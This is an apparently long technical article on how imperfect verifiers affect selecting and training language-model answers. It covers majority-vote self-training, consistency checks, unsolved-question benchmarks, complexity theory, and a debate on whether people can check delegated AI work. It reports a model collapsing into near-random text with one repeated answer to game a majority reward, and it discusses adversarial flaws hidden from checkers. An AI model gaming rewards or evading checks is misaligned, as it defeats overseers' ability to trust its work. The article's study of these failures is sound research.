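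At the start of training on the AIME 2024 problems, only 37 percent of the labels were correct, but 92 percent of the rewards were. For example, suppose the correct answer is 12 and the model produces ten answers. Three are 20, one is 12, and the other six are all different and wrong. The label is the most common answer, 20, so the three answers of 20 wrongly get a reward of 1 and the correct answer wrongly gets 0. The other six correctly get 0, so six of the ten rewards are correct even though the label is wrong.

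The 92 percent figure overstates how good the rewards are. The untrained model solved about 13 percent of these problems, so a verifier that rejected every answer would have given the correct reward about 87 percent of the time. When the label is wrong, every positive reward goes to a wrong answer. In the example, the true positive rate is 0 and the false positive rate is 3/9, so J is −0.33.

The useful signal comes from problems where the majority is right, because the rewards there are the same as ground truth would give. At the start, 37 percent of the majority answers were correct, compared with only 13 percent of individual answers, which left a lot of room for improvement. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent. Its labels improved too, and by the end its individual answers were more accurate on average than its majority answers had been at the start. The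 problems may have been in the model's original training data, which Gupta and Joshi consider a threat to all such results. A Llama model improved less, from 4.6 to 10.0 percent.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of reward for longer training on a larger dataset of 17,398 mathematics problems. At first, accuracy on other problems rose as fast as it did with reference answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every question. This is the easiest way to earn the full reward, because identical answers always agree with their majority.

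*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) explains why such training can't correct a popular mistake. Each update makes the majority answer more likely, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. If each update doubled its odds, a majority answer that started at 40 percent probability would pass 99 percent after eight updates, whether or not it was correct. In a related experiment, the researchers trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confident answers. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference.

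This process alone would leave accuracy near the level of the initial vote. Accuracy falls further in the later collapse because the model can replace all its different answers with one. Even with training settings tuned for stability, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps. Small datasets were safer, which fits the good results on AIME 2024, a set of only 30 problems.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the majority reward is reliable only while the correct answer holds the majority. When it does not, training can do damage that the average score doesn't show. According to Gupta and Joshi, the three models in that study lost 21.6 percent of the problems and newly learned 0.7 percent, yet their average accuracy stayed flat or rose. This can happen if a model answers the remaining problems correctly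 more often than before.

Several different models might share fewer errors than many samples from one model. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer each question in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. The last answer served as the reference, and models received larger updates when their own answers did less to predict it. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points on three mathematics benchmarks. Training lasted only five passes through the data, too few to show whether mixing models prevents collapse.

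### Related questions whose answers must fit together

Asking a different question may expose a mistake that the generator makes every time, which repeating the same question can't do. Software testers have used this idea since 1998, when the computer scientist T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed metamorphic testing for programs whose correct output nobody knows. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.2 can still check a program by running it on 1.2 and on π − 1.2, because the two results must be equal. If all roads run both ways, the shortest route from A to B must be as long as the shortest route from B to A. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation.

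The same method works for reasoning problems. Suppose someone drives to a town at 60 km/h and returns by the same road at 30 km/h. The average speed is 40 km/h, because the return takes twice as long. A common mistake is to average the two speeds and answer 45 km/h. The table shows how a solver who always makes this mistake would answer related questions.

| Question | Correct answer | Answer from averaging the speeds |
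|---|---|---|
| Out at 60, back at 30: what is the average speed? | 40 | 45 |
| Out at 30, back at 60: what is the average speed? | 40 | 45 |
| Out at 120, back at 60: what is the average speed? | 80 | 90 |
| Out at 60, with the average from the first row: what is the return speed? | 30 | 30 |
| If the town is 60 km away, how long does the trip in the first row take? | 3 hours | 3 hours |

Swapping the two speeds must leave the average unchanged, doubling both must double it, and the reversed question must give 30. The wrong answers satisfy all three relations. Only the last question exposes the mistake, because 120 km in three hours is 40 km/h, not 45. It works because it reaches the average by a different method, where the solver doesn't make the same mistake.

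A violated relation proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, even if nobody knows the correct ones, but it doesn't show which. A solver who answers 40 to the question in the first row and 90 to the one in the third is inconsistent, but the 40 is right. A verifier that rejects an answer whenever the set is inconsistent will therefore reject some correct answers. Suppose a generator is right 90 percent of the time on each of four related questions, independently, and any error breaks a relation. The verifier would then reject 27 percent of correct answers to the original question, because that is the chance of at least one error in the other three.

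Consistent answers can still all be wrong. Blum and Kannan's checker for network isomorphism can limit this risk because it draws its related questions at random, in a form that doesn't reveal the expected reply. A few variants written by hand don't offer the same guarantee. The assumed relation between the answers also has to be right, and a reworded question can differ slightly in meaning and so have a different correct answer.

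Consistency checks are especially attractive for models that are better at a task than the people testing them. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed this use in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). Few people can tell whether a top chess program has judged a difficult position correctly, but anyone can give it an equivalent position, such as a mirror image, and compare the two evaluations. The researchers found a chess program that gave opposite evaluations to equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that a sports record would improve and then worsen over the years, although a record can only improve. A model acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's criminal record.

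Each of these violations proves an error, so counting them gives a minimum number of errors. A model with no violations could still be wrong about every position if its errors are consistent with each other.

This is also a weakness when consistency is used as a training reward. Some methods reward a model for giving the same answer to a question and a reworded version of it. According to *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), this usually only delays reward hacking. A model that gives the same answer to every question passes any rewording check. It would fail a check with rescaled numbers, where the correct answer changes, but a model that always averaged the speeds would pass both.

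### Benchmarks of unsolved questions

Some benchmarks now use questions that nobody is known to have answered. For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) started from about 3 million unanswered questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They kept questions that were at least two years old and had many views and votes, used models to remove vague or easy ones, and had people choose the final 500. The questions range from mathematics to identifying a half-remembered science fiction story.

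Without an answer key, Nie and colleagues screen the answers in three stages:

1. A model infers from the answer what the question must have been, and compares this with the actual question.
2. A model looks for factual and logical errors.
3. A model judges whether the answer is correct and complete.

Each stage repeats its check, and an answer must pass every time. The first stage, a kind of reversed question, can catch an answer that misses the point, but a wrong answer on the right topic will pass.

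To find out how well such screens work, the researchers tested them on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult benchmark that does have an answer key. Only 65 of the answers were correct. The published rates imply the following counts for three of the screens:

| An answer passes if | Answers that passed | Correct answers among them | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
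| most of five models judge it correct | 328 | 59 (18%) | 6 |
| all five models judge it correct | 84 | 21 (25%) | 44 |
| two models both pass it at all three stages | 40 | 16 (40%) | 49 |

Requiring more agreement raised the share of correct answers from 13 percent among all 500 to 40 percent among those that passed, but it also rejected three-quarters of the correct answers. The strictest screen classified 85.4 percent of answers correctly, slightly less than a screen that rejected everything.

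On the unsolved questions, the best model's answers passed the screening 15 percent of the time. Across all models, answers to 144 questions passed. Experts or the people who had asked the questions checked the answers to 91 of these and found correct answers to 10. Many of the wrong answers cited publications that do not exist, which the screening had missed. The screening probably also rejected some correct answers, so the pass rate is a poor measure of how many questions a model has solved.

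Automatic screening can't determine which model is best either. When Nie and colleagues ranked models with six different validators, four models came first under at least one of them. The researchers therefore rank models by the number of answers that people have verified, and run a public website where anyone can review the answers. The results are from August 2025, so they show how the screening performed but not what current models can solve.

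### How far a few outside checks help

Training on majority answers fails because nothing outside the model can contradict a popular mistake. Chen, Fu and colleagues added an outside check for mathematics problems:

1. The model answers a problem eight times, and the most common answer becomes the candidate.
2. Other software translates the problem and the candidate into a formal statement and tries to prove it in Lean.
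3. If the proof succeeds, every answer that matches the candidate earns 1 and the others earn 0.
4. If it fails, answers that match the candidate receive a small penalty. The others gain or lose reward depending on how common they are among themselves.

Proving only the most common answer reduces the amount of checking, since each group of eight answers needs one check. The table shows the average scores on nine benchmarks after training with three kinds of reward.

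| Model | Majority answer | Majority answer with proof check | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.6 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.9 | 31.9 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 | 43.9 | 43.9 |

Training with the proof check worked about as well as training with reference answers, despite the check's errors. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5 percent were correct, which is the figure Gupta and Joshi cite, and it accepted 88.0 percent of all correct answers. A model judge accepted more of the correct answers, 96.1 percent, but only 75.9 percent of the answers it accepted were correct, and training with it gave lower average scores on all three models.

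Another result in the same paper gives reason for caution about differences of a few points. In one version of the method, answers that matched the candidate earned a reward of 1 even when the proof failed. As described, this version gives the same rewards as plain majority voting, because the outcome of the proof no longer matters. Yet it scored 4.4 points lower than majority voting on the smaller Qwen model and 7.3 points lower on the larger one. Chen, Fu and colleagues attribute this to the reinforcement of false majorities, but that can't explain why two methods with identical rewards scored differently. Chance or a difference in the training set-up seems more likely.

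Even a weak outside check can improve a vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool-using verifier to give some answers more weight. Gupta and Joshi report that only 25 to 39 percent of the answers this verifier accepted were correct, but that the weighted vote still produced better training than a plain one in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. If only 10 percent of all answers were correct, for example, an accepted answer would still be more likely than average to be right. Discarding every answer the verifier rejected made the results worse, presumably because it removed too many correct ones.

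A small set of problems with reference answers can also show when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy on this set during training and keeping the version of the model from before accuracy declined. This preserves the early gains, but it doesn't let further training add to them.

Kohli cites a proof that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can more than halve the number of ground-truth labels needed to measure that model's accuracy.

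In training, it matters which problems get reference answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which reference answers for 20 percent of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose the problems at random. Random selection often wastes reference answers on problems where the majority was already right.

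## Whether checking is easier than solving

Much of the case for verifiers rests on the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Whether it is easier depends on what comes with the answer and how many different answers the check has to handle.

The claim that 8,633 is the product of two primes is easy to check if it comes with the factors, 89 and 97. Computer scientists call such evidence a certificate. Without the factors, the claim is a bare answer, and the checker has to search for them. Some bare answers are still easy to check. For example, the claim that 8,634 is the product of two primes is easy to reject. The number is even and its digits add up to 21, so it is divisible by both 2 and 3 and must have more than two prime factors.

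A check that works for every number can't rely on such shortcuts. Writing such a check is a third task, separate from solving the problem and from checking a particular answer. Agents do this when they write a verifier from a task description.

### Sudoku and the class NP

In a Sudoku, the solver fills a 9 by 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 by 3 box contains each digit once. To check a completed grid, a program reads the nine cells in each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes, which takes 243 readings, and confirms that the original clues are unchanged. On a larger grid with n cells per side, the check takes about 3n² readings. Finding the solution looks much harder. A puzzle with 51 empty cells has 9⁵¹ possible fillings, a number with 49 digits. Good solving programs rule out most of these without trying them, but nobody knows a method that stays fast on every puzzle as the grids grow.

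The class NP consists of yes-or-no questions, such as "does this puzzle have a solution?", for which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. For Sudoku, the certificate is the completed grid.

P is the class of questions that a program can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Every question in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer itself. The P versus NP problem is whether NP contains any questions that are not in P. Most computer scientists believe it does, but the problem remains open. Sudoku on grids of any size is one of the hardest problems in NP, so a polynomial-time method for it would prove that P equals NP.

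The theory describes how the work grows as the problem gets larger. It has little bearing on the 9 by 9 puzzle in a newspaper, which an ordinary computer solves in a fraction of a second.

### Proving that there is no solution or no bug

NP requires a certificate when the answer is "yes" but, as the newsletter Computer Things points out, not when it is "no". Some unsolvable Sudokus have an obvious fault, such as two 5s among the clues in one row. For others, the only known proof may be a record of every dead end in a search, which can be too long to check. Nobody knows whether all unsolvable puzzles have short certificates of some other kind.

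Claims that a solution is the best possible can have the same difficulty, but some have a simple certificate. Zhou and colleagues mention convex optimisation, where a dual certificate proves such a claim. Suppose a workshop has four hours for sawing and five for painting. A chair takes one hour of sawing and two of painting, and a table takes two of sawing and one of painting. Two chairs and a table use up all the time. Adding up the hours proves that no plan makes more than three pieces, since each piece takes three hours and the workshop has nine.

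Showing that a program has no bugs can be harder than showing that it has one. A single input that makes the program fail proves that it has a bug. But if the input can be any 64-bit number, testing every input at a billion per second would take more than 580 years. A formal proof can replace the testing, but it may be long and hard to find.

For any set of axioms, there are programs that run forever but can't be proved to do so. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, an essay on software verification, explains this with the halting theorem, Alan Turing's result that no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. If some set of axioms could prove, for every program, either that it stops or that it doesn't, a computer could list all the proofs until it reached the relevant one. It could then decide the question for every program, which is impossible. According to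 *P vs. NP for Dummies*, a blog post for general readers, there is also no general way to tell whether a proof doesn't exist or just hasn't been found yet.

For any program that stops, the number of steps it takes is a certificate that it stops. Computer Things describes checking this certificate by running the program for that many steps and seeing whether it has stopped. But the number can be so large that no computer could finish the check.

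### When producing an answer is easier

A computer can pick two 300-digit primes and multiply them almost at once. Someone who sees only the 600-digit product can quickly confirm that it isn't prime, but no efficient method is publicly known for deciding whether it has exactly two prime factors. Whoever made the number can make that check easy by supplying the factors as a certificate.

The producer can choose which number to make, while the checker has to work with whatever number it is given. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (Peyrichou, 2026) describes the same imbalance in formal grammars, which are sets of rules that define the valid strings of a language. A generator can apply any of the available rules, and its work is proportional to the number it applies. A recogniser has to work out how the rules could have produced a given string. For a common type of grammar, a standard method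 does this in a number of steps proportional to the cube of the string's length. The generator loses its advantage when it can't choose freely. For example, producing a sentence with a prescribed meaning can be as hard as analysing one, or harder.

| Task | Producing an example | Checking it with a certificate | A check for every bare answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution to a given large Sudoku | No efficient method known | No certificate needed | Easy |
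| A product of two large primes | Easy | Easy | No efficient public method known |
| A program that stops | Easy | Possible, but perhaps very slow | Impossible |
| A program that never stops | Easy | Some have no proof to check | Impossible |

### Wentworth and Christiano on delegation

In the 2022 post "Verification is not easier than generation in general", the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that people believe checking is easier than solving because they think of problems in NP. Solutions to these problems are easy to check by definition, so they show only that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy. His counterexample was the halting problem. It is easy to write a program that halts, but no general method can determine whether any given program halts.

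Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that the confidence comes from everyday experience. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and seeing that software is useful is easier than programming it. Investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. These examples matter to both men because their underlying dispute is over whether people can safely delegate work to AI systems.

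**Borderline cases.** Christiano compared the halting example to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can do this by making a 12-inch pile, but deciding whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies takes precise instruments and a definition of "tall". This doesn't mean that checking a tall pile is harder than making one. Wentworth didn't think borderline cases were the main issue. He replied that a check has to work for every input, which is hardest when someone is choosing inputs to defeat it.

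A customer who receives the doubtful pile can ask for a taller one. Similarly, Christiano would reject any program that didn't obviously stop and ask for another. Another participant in the discussion suggested a simple rule: accept only programs without loops or recursive calls. All of these stop, so the rule has a false positive rate of 0. Its true positive rate is low, because many programs with loops stop too, but that matters little if the programmer can easily write another. Wentworth objected that an adversary would look for an answer that passes the check and seems fine to the customer, so nobody would ask for another attempt.

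**Hidden flaws.** According to Wentworth, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. If missing one carried the death penalty, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that under the same penalty for making an error, nobody would feel competent to write a paper either, and that delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching a flaw. This is convincing for a contractor who fears being caught, or for mistakes that can be repaired later, but much less so if a single undetected flaw could do irreversible damage. The two agreed that verifying that arbitrary software is secure is harder than writing secure software. Christiano's explanation was that an attacker can hide one flaw anywhere in the software, while the defender has to check all of it.

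**Flaws that are easy to confirm.** Christiano's most important argument was that a security hole may be hard to find but is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. So one AI system could search another's work for flaws, and people would only have to check its reports. In the terms used above, the claim that a program has a bug has a certificate even where the claim that it has no bugs doesn't. He asked for an example of a security hole that is really hard to confirm.

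Wentworth answered that people would rarely notice such examples even if they were common, because whoever found one would struggle to convince anybody. He took the unreliability of juries as a sign that jurors can fail to recognise a fault in one lawyer's case even when the other lawyer exposes it. Christiano replied that there should then be intermediate cases, such as flaws that take an expert ten or 100 hours to confirm. In software, someone can also settle a dispute by using the alleged security hole to break in. Christiano had looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, where programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could quickly understand the tricks once someone explained them.

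Wentworth's general point is correct, as the table shows. Christiano's proposal doesn't need checking to be easier in general, but it needs a critic that finds and reports the flaws. One reader of the exchange objected that confirming and fixing reported flaws one at a time never establishes that none are left. The chance that a flaw remains depends on the critic's detection rate. Suppose a program has a 50 percent chance of being flawed, and the critic catches 90 percent of flawed programs with no false alarms. If the critic reports nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 9 percent. If the flaw was designed to escape that critic, the chance may hardly fall at all.

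### The verifier's law

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, made a related claim about training in July 2025. His post *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the ease of training AI to solve a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. One of its examples is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to program, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. People can also make a task more verifiable by preparing an answer key or a set of tests. This may take a lot of work, but checking each candidate answer afterwards takes little effort.

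The law can hold even when checking is as hard as solving. A program can check the sum of two long numbers by adding them again, which takes as much work as solving the problem but gives a perfect training reward for almost no compute. Training needs a verifier that is accurate enough and takes little enough compute to run many times. Even with a perfect verifier, a model has nothing to learn from if all its attempts fail.

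"Verifiable" also has to mean that the whole task can be checked. A visitor can see that a website loads and displays photographs, but not whether it stores passwords safely or could handle a billion users. A model trained on the visitor's verdict would learn to build sites that satisfy visitors, but not necessarily ones that meet those other requirements. With that qualification, the law is a useful rule of thumb, though not a measured relationship, because verifiability has no agreed unit.

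### Picking, checking and solving

Chandak and colleagues add a third ability to the comparison, picking the correct answer from a list. They compare perfect versions of all three. Picking is easier than checking in the sense that a perfect checker can also pick, by testing each option and choosing the one that passes, but a perfect picker can't check. It works only if one of the options is correct, so it can't tell whether a single answer is wrong.

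How checking compares with solving depends on how many correct answers a question has. If there is only one, a perfect solver can check a candidate by solving the question and comparing the two answers. A perfect checker can solve the question only by trying candidates until one passes, which may take exponentially many attempts. If there are many correct answers, a candidate that differs from the solver's answer may still be correct, so comparing them helps little. Solving by trial and error gets easier, however, because more candidates pass. If one in four possible answers is correct, the checker needs to try four random candidates on average.

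Having many correct answers doesn't always make checking hard. There are infinitely many odd numbers, but the last digit is enough to recognise one.

Chandak and colleagues also measured all three abilities on MMLU-Pro and the hardest MATH problems, using open-weight Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters. Picking was by far the easiest. Scores for checking and solving were close, and the smaller models were worse at checking than at solving.

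The scoring made checking look harder than it was, though. The model judged each option separately and got credit for a question only if it accepted the correct option and rejected all the others. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question. A model with an independent 95 percent chance of judging each option correctly would get all ten right on about 60 percent of ten-option questions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether checking one answer is harder than producing one.

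### The generation-verification gap

A more practical approach is to measure how much a verifier improves a generator's answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap for this purpose. Let f be a generator that gives answer y to question x with probability f(y | x). A verifier g scores each answer, and the score determines a weight w(x, y). If the verifier only accepts or rejects, the weight is 1 or 0. The reweighted generator f_g gives answer y with a probability proportional to f(y | x) · w(x, y). The gap is the resulting change in average accuracy:

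gap(f, g) = accuracy of f_g − accuracy of f

When the same model is both generator and verifier, the gap measures how much accuracy the model could gain by judging its own answers. A second measure, the relative gap, divides the gain on each question by the largest possible gain, which is 1 minus the original accuracy, and averages the results.

For questions of equal difficulty and a verifier that accepts or rejects, the gap follows from the verifier's error rates. If p is the generator's accuracy and a = p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR is the share of answers accepted, then

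gap = p·(1 − p)·J / a

So the gap is positive whenever J is positive and the generator is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Its size also depends heavily on p, as the next table shows for the earlier verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2.

| Accuracy before filtering | Accuracy after filtering | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 14 points | 0.15 |
| 30% | 66% | 36 points | 0.51 |
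| 90% | 98% | 8 points | 0.76 |

The same verifier produces a gap of 8, 14 or 36 points, so a larger gap on one task doesn't show that checking is easier there. The generator may just have had more room to improve.

Song and colleagues measured the gap on models from 2023 and 2024. Each model produced 128 answers per question and then judged each of them. On GSM8K and MATH, the smallest models gained nothing from their own verdicts for nearly all checking methods. For some methods, the relative gap increased steadily with the computation used to train the model. When one model checked another's answers, the gap was larger if the checking model was stronger and smaller if the answering model was stronger.

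The most surprising result came from Sudoku. Song and colleagues used 288 4-by-4 puzzles, where checking a solution means checking only 12 groups of four cells.

| Model | Accuracy before filtering | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.7% | −0.1 points |
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| Qwen2, 72 billion | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

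The largest model nearly tripled its accuracy by checking its own Sudoku grids, but the others gained nothing. Sudoku is a standard example of a problem whose solutions are easy to check, yet some models that benefited from checking school mathematics could not check Sudoku grids. Song and colleagues suggest that the models had seen many examples of checked mathematics in training but few of checked Sudokus. Complexity theory counts the steps that a correct checking program needs, but a language model asked to check a grid may not carry out those steps reliably.

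On trivia questions, even the largest model gained less than one percentage point. Song and colleagues had expected this, because a model needs to know the same fact to answer a question and to check the answer.

### Why stronger generators are harder to check

Zhou and colleagues compared 15 models and found that strong generators' errors are harder to catch. When Qwen2.5-72B checked mathematics, it rejected 68 percent of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every correct solution, its J would be 0.68 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.17 for Qwen3-32B.

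The comparison used only problems on which every generator gave at least one wrong answer, so the drop isn't simply due to strong models failing only on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues found that weak generators more often made surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. Strong generators tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Some of the drop may also come from faulty ground truth, which distorts the results of strong models more.

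Many of the verifiers checked a solution by solving the problem themselves and comparing the results, which fails when their own solution is wrong. On hard problems, 39.1 percent of the false rejections that Zhou and colleagues examined involved such a mistake. Models that were better at solving problems were usually better at checking them, as would be expected when checking includes solving. But on the hardest mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 0.65, even for the more capable models.

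The gap was therefore largest for generators of modest ability, whose errors were easy to catch. On one set of fairly easy problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference fell to 2.5 points.

### Checking one's own proofs

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, compared solving with checking on proofs. They collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps and found 58 percent of them correct. Each model then judged the steps of its own solutions. For every solution, the researchers compared the share of steps that were correct (the solve rate) with the share on which the model's verdict was right (the verification rate). The verification rate was usually higher, which they took as a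 sign that checking tends to be easier.

A verification rate above the solve rate is only weak evidence that checking is easier than solving. If seven of a solution's ten steps are correct, the solve rate is 70 percent. A verifier that accepts every step without reading it is right about the same seven, so its verification rate is also 70 percent. To exceed the solve rate, a verifier only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones. Some verifiers don't do even this. Pandit and colleagues found that weak verifiers accepted almost every step.

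The share of correct steps also overstates how well the models solve problems. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only four of its 72 proofs were correct throughout. Balanced accuracy over all 1,860 steps is better evidence that the models can check. It was 87 percent for GPT-5, 83 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 71 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, with J values of about 0.73, 0.67 and 0.41. The models' verdicts were therefore better than chance, but there is no equivalent measure of solving to compare these figures with.

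### Learning to check without learning to solve

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used Hamiltonian cycles to test whether a model can become a good checker of problems it never learns to solve. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every node once and returns to the start. Like a Sudoku solution, it is easy to check, but nobody knows an efficient method that always finds one.

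The researchers trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on pairs of routes through the same network, one of which was a Hamiltonian cycle. They took a route's score from the model's own probabilities:

score = β · ln(probability after training / probability before training)

Given pairs of routes on new networks, the model scored the correct route higher in 99.3 percent of pairs. But when asked to produce a route, it never found a Hamiltonian cycle, even on the networks it had trained on.

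The formula shows how both results are possible. Suppose an untrained model has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a correct route. If training makes every correct route ten times as probable and hardly changes the others, every correct route scores higher than every wrong one, but the chance of producing a correct route is still one in 100 million. Razin and colleagues proved more generally that a model can score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin δ while its chance of producing a correct answer rises by a factor of at most e^(δ/β).

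This shows that a model can learn to check without learning to solve, at least for this kind of scoring. The 99.3 percent is the model's accuracy at choosing between two routes, where guessing would give 50 percent. To accept or reject a single route, the model would also need a cut-off score that works across different networks.

### Recognising a fact before recalling it

A fact can be easier to recognise than to recall, as people often find with names. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish this gap from the computational gap of Sudoku and from an aesthetic gap, such as recognising great prose without being able to write it. They invented 150 facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open-weight models on ten differently worded sentences about each fact.

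The models consistently learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. At some point in training, a model could tell whether Hoibalbali was the cure but couldn't name the cure when asked. With enough training, the gap usually closed. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the original answers collapsed, while the ability to verify them declined more slowly.

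Larger commercial models showed a similar pattern on real facts. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right half the time. When the question included a proposed score, it accepted 80 percent of the correct scores and rejected 88 percent of the wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, was 84 percent. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 50 percent for producing scores, because a model that knows nothing about basketball can get a balanced accuracy of 50 percent by accepting every score, but would almost never guess an exact one.

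The other experiments have different baselines, so their scores can't be compared directly either:

| Experiment | What the model checks | Measure | Result if it accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Its own answers | Gain in accuracy | 0 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Answers by 15 models | Balanced accuracy | 50% |
| Pandit and colleagues | Steps of its own proofs | Share of correct verdicts | Equal to the solve rate |
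| Razin and colleagues | A correct and a wrong route | Correct route scores higher | 50%, counting ties as half |
| Davidson and colleagues | Answers that researchers supply | Balanced accuracy | 50% |
| Chandak and colleagues | Every option of a question | All verdicts correct | 0% |

The source of the candidates also helps explain why Davidson and colleagues found a gap on facts and Song and colleagues found almost none. Suppose a model always says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, but would accept Canberra and reject Sydney if given them to check. It would check both correctly in a test that supplies the answers, but when the test uses the model's own answers, all 128 candidates are Sydney, so filtering can't raise its accuracy. Filtering also can't help on questions the model always gets right. A model can therefore answer 41 percent of trivia questions correctly, recognise the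 right answer to many of the others, and still have a gap near zero.

Checking is also harder when the wrong answers are plausible. Davidson and colleagues note that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

For facts that change, checking can be less reliable than answering. Davidson and colleagues took models that had learned an invented fact and trained them on sentences that replaced the answer with a new one. The models then gave the new answer when asked for it, but accepted both answers when asked to verify them, because nothing in the training indicated that the old one was now wrong. Commercial models made a milder version of this mistake with the weekly American music charts. They were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held the position in question a week earlier or later than if it was picked at random from the top ten.

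## Selecting and training with a verifier that makes mistakes

Developers rarely have a perfect verifier, so they use imperfect ones to select answers and train models. Unlike selection, training changes the model that generates the answers, and can make it produce more of the mistakes that the verifier misses.

### Sampling until a candidate passes

The simplest way to select is to draw candidates until the verifier accepts one, and return it. On a single problem every attempt has the same chances, so an answer accepted on the fiftieth attempt is exactly as likely to be correct as one accepted on the first. Extra attempts only make it more likely that the verifier accepts something. Let p be the generator's accuracy on the problem and s = p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR the chance that one attempt passes. Iyengar gives the chance of returning a correct answer within N attempts:

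chance = (p·TPR / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the precision ceiling, and the second approaches 1 as N grows.

Across many problems, more attempts do make the returned answers less reliable. Suppose a generator is right 60 percent of the time on half the problems and 2 percent of the time on the other half, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 5 percent of wrong ones. The last column of the table shows a score that adds one point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer.

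| Attempts allowed | Problems with a correct answer | Problems with a wrong answer | Share of returned answers that are wrong | Points per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.0% | 3.5% | 10% | 27.6 |
| 2 | 43.3% | 6.1% | 12% | 37.2 |
| 4 | 51.0% | 10.4% | 17% | 40.6 |
| 10 | 55.8% | 19.7% | 26% | 36.0 |
| No limit | 62.9% | 37.1% | 37% | 25.8 |

The verifier accepts an answer to 98 percent of the easy problems within four attempts. After that, nearly all the remaining problems are hard, and 71 percent of the accepted answers to hard problems are wrong. If a wrong answer lowers the score as much as a correct one raises it, sampling without a limit scores lower than trying once.

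Real problem sets are often split in this way. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, answered correctly in an average of 27 percent of its attempts at 128 MATH problems. If the problems had all been equally hard, it would have solved 96 percent of them at least once in ten attempts. Iyengar found that the actual figure was 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

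### When to stop

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs c points, and attempts are free. Another attempt is worth making only if the odds that an answer accepted on that attempt is correct are better than c to 1. In the example, those odds fall with each rejection:

| Attempt | Odds that an answer accepted now is correct |
|---|---|
| First | 9.0 to 1 |
| Second | 4.6 to 1 |
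| Third | 2.3 to 1 |
| Fourth | 1.2 to 1 |
| Fifth | 0.7 to 1 |
| After very many | 0.4 to 1 |

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, the best policy is to stop after four attempts. If it is 4 points, the best policy is to stop after two, and if it is 10, not to try at all. Continuing until an answer passes is right only if the penalty is less than 0.4 points.

Stopping helps here because repeated rejection is evidence that the problem is hard. After four rejections, there is a 97 percent chance that the problem comes from the hard half. Someone who could recognise the hard problems in advance would do better than any fixed limit. With a penalty of 1, they would skip the hard problems and sample without limit on the easy ones, scoring 46.8 points per 100 problems instead of 40.6.

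### Whether weak models can catch up by trying more often

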